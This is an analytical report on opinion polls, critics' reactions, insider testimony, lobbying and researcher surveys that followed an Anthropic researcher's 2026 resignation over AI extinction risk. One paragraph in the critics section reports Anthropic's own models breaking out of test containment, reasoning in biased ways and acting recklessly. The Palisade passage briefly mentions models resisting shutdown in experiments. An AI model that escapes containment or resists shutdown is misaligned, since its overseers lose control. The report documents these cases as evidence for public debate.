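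Polls are the best place to look for a change in public opinion, but few pollsters asked the same question before and after the resignation. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes an earlier poll of 3,008 registered voters by *The Argument*. Two sources cover polls taken afterward. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults by Public First for *Politico*, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one from the end of September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* has the only question that a pollster asked in both August and September.

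| Date in 2026 | What pollsters asked Americans | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% said yes | Jain |
| August | What effect is AI having on society? | 36% said negative | The Straits Times |
| 13–15 September | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Blaze |
| To 20 September | What effect is AI having on society? | 39% said negative | The Straits Times |
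| Published 30 September | Are you concerned about a threat to human survival? | 73% said yes | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Most of the rise from 27% in June to 63% in September comes from a difference in wording, since someone who sees a "moderate" risk of extinction would not call extinction likely. Counting only the two strongest answers gives 37% for September, which is still not comparable with the June figure. Answers to the repeated question, from Reuters/Ipsos, moved by three points. With 1,277 respondents in September, that change could be chance, and the question measured people's general view of AI, which data centers and jobs also affect.

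There is no good evidence that the resignation changed many people's opinion of the danger. But it made far more people aware of the argument, since 69% told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. In June, Jain found that only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and that a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as important. For campaigners, persuading that quarter that AI is important matters more than increasing the number who tell pollsters they are afraid.

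In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted AI slowed but not stopped, partly because most thought the country must develop it faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% put safe development ahead of staying in front of other countries.

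Reactions differed somewhat by party. Coxon's best-known supporter in the Senate was a socialist, and in the *Politico* poll roughly 72% of people on the left saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, compared with 61% on the right. The gap was wider on a pause (58% versus 44%). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. One resignation can't explain a change over three years, but the trend should worry anyone who wants to keep the subject out of party politics.

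### What the critics said

Emily Forlini, who reports on AI for *Fortune*, thought the warning would cause more anxiety than change. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), she complains that Coxon gave the public nothing to act on. He published no emails, described no time when managers ignored a danger, and named no project that a regulator could stop. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected the result to be "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of *Puck* pointed out that Coxon had revealed no secrets about either company, so he wasn't really a whistleblower.

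Krietzberg is right about that, and Coxon's admission that he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic supports the point. But Coxon's main claim was that people in the labs feared extinction more than they let on. An email or a screenshot would be weak evidence for that, because it would show only that one person was frightened. The best evidence is for the people concerned to come forward, and three of Anthropic's safety researchers did so within a day. Forlini is slightly unfair in writing that Coxon offered no remedy, since Coxon had raised both agreements between labs and a temporary ban, though he didn't say who should impose the ban or how.

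Forlini conceded that a warning with little detail might make it easier for the next researcher to speak, because he would not feel obliged to bring proof. That is a good point, but if employees can join in by posting that they too are worried, many will, and the public may hear a lot about their feelings and very little about failed tests or broken monitoring. Those facts would be more useful to people who have a right to know about the danger.

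Security experts had a different complaint. Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, who said the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". He would not predict the future and accepted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. But he thought better security might be the easier place to start if the immediate problem is AI agents touching systems they shouldn't. He was advising closer oversight of the companies, which doesn't require deciding whether AI will kill everyone.

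The evidence complicates that advice. In July, Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its own models mainly to operational failures, because staff had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth, it focused on alignment, because the models had also reasoned in biased ways and behaved recklessly. Better containment would have stopped these models, but it would not have changed what they tried to do. Hall also notes that companies developed their defenses against human attackers, who need sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne thought that thousands of agents working together, if motivated and clever enough, would eventually find a way in.

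Lambert accepted that Coxon meant what he said but thought the public had focused on the least useful part. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. He thinks people inside the labs, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. If he is right, agreement among nine colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among nine strangers. He also objects on technical grounds that AI will speed up some parts of research and leave people to do the rest, so self-improvement will be slower than Coxon fears.

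Several journalists asked why the researchers had waited to speak. Zeteo asked what had taken them "so long" if they had known of the danger all along, and mocked some of them for staying in their jobs. People who want more insiders to speak should probably be gentler with those who have just done so, because an employee who sees the last person ridiculed by both AI's supporters and its critics is less likely to post.

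### What was left by December

The resignation did not stop any company from building more powerful models. OpenAI released new ones in November. Anthropic went public that month at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because of questions about safety.

Talk of a slowdown had become more practical. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published figures on how well its models predict text during pretraining, had asked other companies to do the same, and had suggested using the numbers to measure the pace of progress. A slowdown agreement would need a measure like this, because no company will hold back unless it can see whether its competitors are too. METR, the evaluator, was also working on pacing, and senators were still calling for action.

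Coxon spent the morning after Anthropic's share sale outside its headquarters with protesters who wanted to ban AI that can build its own successors. In The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he said slowing the companies down was "a political problem now, not a technical problem", and that there was probably too little time left for the safety research he would have liked to do.

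Coxon lost some of his moral advantage at Stanford on 9 November, when the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he still held his OpenAI shares, which Coxon himself called "blood money". He answered that he liked money. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he also told Reich that he would give the money away if he thought for a moment that it would change anything. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to donate the full value to AI safety organizations. He was also unsure whether he had been right to leave Anthropic, since he might have done more good by staying to work on safety, and he said he might go back to a lab.

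## Are the warnings sincere, and do the speakers represent their field?

Several lab employees confirmed in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, had described their fears accurately. But posting a sentence of agreement is easy, and people who distrust AI companies had reason to ask whether the fear was real and how much of the field shared it. Later that month Palisade Research, a nonprofit known for experiments in which AI models resisted being shut down, published longer testimony at frominside.ai. It had filmed interviews with 22 people and first released 12, all with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

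The site is meant to let the public hear directly from insiders. Palisade openly says that Coxon was broadly right, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade also admits that the interviewees are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and safety teams are overrepresented. People who fear AI are more likely to apply for safety jobs, so the sample probably leans toward people who were already worried. One of the twelve interviewees, the former Anthropic employee Jeffrey Ladish, has run Palisade.

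### What the insiders say about themselves

Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a risk he considers absurdly high. He says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the danger. Ladish, by contrast, left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Nanda signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by name while employed at DeepMind, so he didn't adopt his position when it became popular. But it is convenient to believe that one's own well-paid job makes the world safer, and outsiders can't check that belief. They would learn more if he said what would make him resign.

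Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, candidly encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, but it isn't obvious which way her pay would bias her. She has a reason to exaggerate the danger if talk of extinction sells AI, and if such talk embarrasses her employer, she has a reason to play the danger down, as Hinton thought anyone working for a company would.

Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, a post he has since left. He puts humanity's chances at 50%, but in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) explains that he doesn't mean the number precisely. He uses it to convey that researchers have not resolved several of the most basic disputes about AI, and he doesn't expect them to do so before it is too late to change course. He therefore wants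 a pause now. He told Reuters that the slowdown Dario Amodei had proposed was not enough, because companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another's agreement and could stop on their own.

Unresolved disputes alone do not justify odds of 50%. Irving says the outcome depends on what AI systems can do, what they are motivated to do, and how people act. If all three had to go wrong for everyone to die, and each independently had a 50% chance of going wrong, the chance of everyone dying would be 12.5%. To reach 50%, he must think some of them are much more likely than not to go wrong, which is a substantive opinion that other experts dispute.

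*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares Irving's estimate with one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table also includes estimates from Nanda and from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

| Speaker | Chance that AI kills everyone | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | None reported | None reported |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | The next decade | None stated |
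| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | None, though he thinks the next 2 to 10 years will decide it | None stated |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Three years | No regulation and no coordinated slowdown |

These numbers do not measure the same thing, so it would be a mistake to average them or conclude that Williams is seven times as worried as Nanda. Researchers have traded such estimates for years, calling them "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes the online panic after Coxon's resignation partly to millions of people discovering this habit all at once. A newcomer may hear "10%" as she would from a surgeon who has done the operation hundreds of times, but Nanda can only be reporting how strongly he believes in the possibility of something that has never happened.

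### The charge that doom sells

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the charge that the warnings are marketing in Undark, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction from AI appeared in 2023. He asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", though he knew many of the signatories, counted some as friends and mentors, and thought most of them sincere.

Calo argued partly that talk of extinction advertises the product. The claim that AI could end the human species suggests that a business without it will fall behind and that a government that regulates it will lose to China. The warning doesn't put customers off because it is always about a future model, and it makes the current one seem more impressive. Calo also thought the warning cost companies little. Reducing bias, energy use or job losses costs them money now, whereas he expected "mitigating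 the risk of extinction" to produce vague white papers and some donations to friendly laboratories.

Other critics added that fear leads to rules that suit large companies. A $5 million license would be a nuisance to Google but would put a start-up out of business, and volunteers who give their models away might be unable to get one. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Andrew Ng, who had been open-minded about the extinction statement in June 2023, told *The Australian Financial Review* that October that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Finally, the warnings make a company look responsible, which helps it hire idealistic staff and get ministers to listen.

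Public warnings about AI risk can be shaped by self-interest even if every speaker is sincere. A company whose researchers disagree can have only those with useful opinions speak publicly. People may also find it easier to keep believing something when their employer, investors and friends all reward it. Evidence that a particular speaker is sincere therefore answers only part of the charge that the warnings are self-interested.

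The charge that the warnings are marketing fits chief executives best. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech* notes that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, and they would profit most if the warning impressed customers. But some of them said so before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He therefore probably did not invent the fear to promote ChatGPT, although fear of what Google might build did help him raise money for a rival.

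The charge fits ordinary lab employees less well because, although most of them own shares, they have little say in how the company advertises. It hardly fits professors such as Bengio and Russell, or MIRI's staff, who want the companies shut down. These people have other interests, since authors sell books and nonprofits depend on donors who are frightened of AI. The equivalent charge against MIRI would be that its warnings bring in donations.

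Not everyone who resigns in protest talks about extinction. *The People Who Know AI Best Are Quitting* (Noetel, 2026) reports that Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that permitted "killer drones". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn because he thought the industry wasn't nearly careful enough. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson isn't very worried about existential risk, and his complaint seems unlikely to serve as advertising.

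One of Calo's readers replied that perhaps the signatories wanted people to believe in the danger because they believed in it themselves. They might think that no company could safely stop alone and that everyone needed a common rule, which would explain why people who fear a technology both build it and ask for regulation. But a company that wanted to look worried while carrying on would say the same thing, so we need other evidence to tell the two apart.

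### Shares, private messages and lobbying

A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity when a person who did not believe the warning would not have made it. A warning can also benefit the speaker, for example through attention or job offers. An insincere speaker gives a warning only if he gains more than he gives up. A sincere speaker also values other people hearing the warning, and if he values that enough, he will speak even when he gives up more than he gains. When a speaker has clearly given up more than he gained, listeners can infer that he places considerable value on people hearing the warning and means what he says.

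Daniel Kokotajlo, who also appears on frominside.ai, passes this test easily. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when, according to 80,000 Hours, that meant giving up his equity. OpenAI later backed down, but he had already made his decision. Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested. He became famous worldwide, but he seems not to have expected nearly that much fame, and *b* is the benefit a speaker expects beforehand. His critics held it against him that he kept his OpenAI shares. The shares would lose value if governments stopped the companies, as he said governments might need to, and gain value if fear helps sell AI, so keeping them is weak evidence either way.

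Failing to make a sacrifice is weaker evidence about a speaker's sincerity than making one. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may still want the money, or may think, as Nanda does, that they are more useful inside an AI company.

Private statements are useful evidence of sincerity because the speakers have no customers to impress. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's staff wrote in an internal chat that he had only made public what they had all been saying. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes a November Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Rank-and-file employees feared that some internal systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders cared more about winning the race. Some wanted all training of new models to stop, while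 others were confident that people would always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it became. Employees who talk to reporters may be unusually unhappy, but those who accuse their own bosses of recklessness are not doing it as marketing.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed frontier lab researchers at length and off the record. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with her, writes that these researchers acknowledge the risks and build anyway, for very different reasons. Some are truly optimistic, some think the technology will arrive whatever they do, some are afraid of ending up in a "permanent underclass", and some believe they are building a worthy successor to humanity. These conversations support insiders' claims that colleagues take the danger seriously in private. They also show that some researchers who acknowledge the danger don't share Coxon's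 alarm.

Lobbying is the best test of a company's sincerity, because it shows what the company asks for when few people are watching. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, accuses Anthropic of quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would make it extremely hard to stop a dangerous model. To halt training, the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would need to show that the danger was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would owe the regulator no deference, and any order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, submit to independent evaluation or report incidents.

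Anthropic could defend parts of this bill. Governments do abuse emergency powers, and courts are a reasonable check on them. But the bill would require the danger to be "present or impending", and Wiblin doubts whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade almost certainly would not. The bill is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's public position that AI might kill everyone and that the industry should slow down.

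The bill doesn't fit the simplest version of the capture theory either, since a company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would not write such weak ones. Altman's record doesn't fit it well either. In May 2023 he recommended to the Senate that a new agency license the most powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Laws that campaigners won, such as California's SB 53, put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups avoid most of the cost. In general, the large companies have warned loudly and then asked for light regulation. Calo had noticed this by 2023, when Altman was threatening to pull out of Europe if its rules became too burdensome.

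The evidence of sincerity is stronger for employees than for executives. Employees who risked money or a career almost certainly mean what they say, and most of the others probably do too. The executives may well be afraid too, but their companies' lobbying gives the public good reason to judge them by the text of the bills they support rather than by their tone.

### Two surveys with very different answers

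Coxon and frominside.ai's interviewees could all be sincere and still be unusual in their field. In 2023, Ng passed on Christopher Manning's view that a quiet majority of AI researchers did not share the fear. The results of two large surveys from 2024 seem to conflict on this.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about the future of AI since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth of these surveys, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers, which the team ran from University College London.

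| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | June–July 2024 |
| Researchers invited | 19,874 who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023 | 99,516 who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020 |
| Answers analyzed | 1,580, of which 1,489 on extinction | 4,260, of which 3,718 on the main worry |
| Question | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
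| Result | Median 10%, mean 18% | 3.4% named existential risk |

In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. The median a year earlier was 5%. At UCL, Ananya Karanam categorized most of the written answers by hand. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, just behind not understanding how models reach their answers and well behind hype.

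O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, object that AI Impacts is interested in existential risk and treats researchers as forecasters, although nobody has special access to the future. They argue that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that many people used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses can disprove this. She also claims a higher response rate, 15% for her 2023 survey against 4% for UCL's. O'Donovan and colleagues give their own rate as 7.6%, because they count everyone who started the questionnaire, while Grace counts only the answers they analyzed. By her count, AI Impacts' 2024 survey had a response rate of about 8%.

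More than nine in ten of the people each team invited are missing from its results, and those who worry about extinction might have been more willing to answer AI Impacts. Grace has a good reply. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, respondents received $50, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Most importantly, she looked separately at people who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the questionnaire just to warn about AI. She published this check for 2023, before the median rose to 10%.

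### How both can be right

The UCL team asked respondents what worried them most, while AI Impacts asked how likely they thought a particular outcome was. The answers can differ without contradicting each other, just as a homeowner may worry most about her mortgage and still think there is a 5% chance that the river will flood her house.

If both surveys describe the same field, about 51% of researchers think there is at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, while only about 3.4% name existential risk as their main worry. At least 47% must therefore take the chance seriously but worry more about something else. AI Impacts found something similar within its own sample. When it asked which developments over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% chose the spread of false information, 77% the manipulation of public opinion, and only 46% a powerful AI with badly set goals.

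The same thing happened in a study of 272 experts, who could revise their answers after seeing others' reasoning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. But when the experts listed their top three concerns, no risk appeared on more than 26.8% of the lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

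Differences in wording also explain part of the gap between the two surveys. AI Impacts' question covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, and some respondents may find that more likely, or less dreadful, than extinction. UCL's figure of 3.4% leaves out related worries, and Karanam acknowledges that it "doesn't tell the full story". Another 4.0% wrote about keeping AI under control or aligned with human values. Adding the answers about advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment brings the total to 12% at most, since one answer could fall into several categories. That would still leave seven in eight researchers with some other main worry.

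If a researcher really believed in a 10% chance that everyone would die, it is hard to see why she would worry more about hype, unless she thought the danger was decades away. A less flattering possibility is that she had never put a number on the risk until AI Impacts asked, and 10% felt like a sensible way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". People who forecast for a living tend to give lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and forecasters with excellent track records put it at 0.38%. Those estimates predate ChatGPT and cover only extinction.

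Manning was therefore partly right, since most researchers don't seem to be afraid in the way that Coxon is. But most of those who answered the AI Impacts survey would not tell the public that the danger is negligible. The evidence supports the claim that half of the AI researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, but not the claims that AI researchers are terrified or that they agree on what to do. When asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

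Researchers may have become more worried since 2024. Cybernews surveyed 103 of them between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently about the same survey, says that more than half favored slowing or stopping it. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Most still thought the greatest dangers lay in how people use AI, and nearly half expected its long-term effects to be good. The comparison with 2024 is shaky because the sample was small and the question was different.

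### The people inside the labs

Coxon said that people building the most powerful systems were afraid, and did not claim to speak for AI researchers in general. Neither survey can confirm or refute his statement. More than three-quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organizations. Karanam found that people in industry named existential risk about as often as academics did, but "industry" includes everyone from chip designers to people who automate call centers. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few frontier lab staff, because the labs now publish less in the places it draws names from.

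It's hard to guess which way lab staff would differ. They see unreleased models and failed tests before anyone else, which could make them more worried. Some chose their employer because it talked about the danger. But people who think it is wrong to build such systems mostly don't apply, and the UCL respondents who worked for companies were more likely than the others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Anthropic or OpenAI could ask all its staff AI Impacts' question anonymously and publish the answers, broken down by team. The public would learn more from that than from Palisade's other ten interviews.
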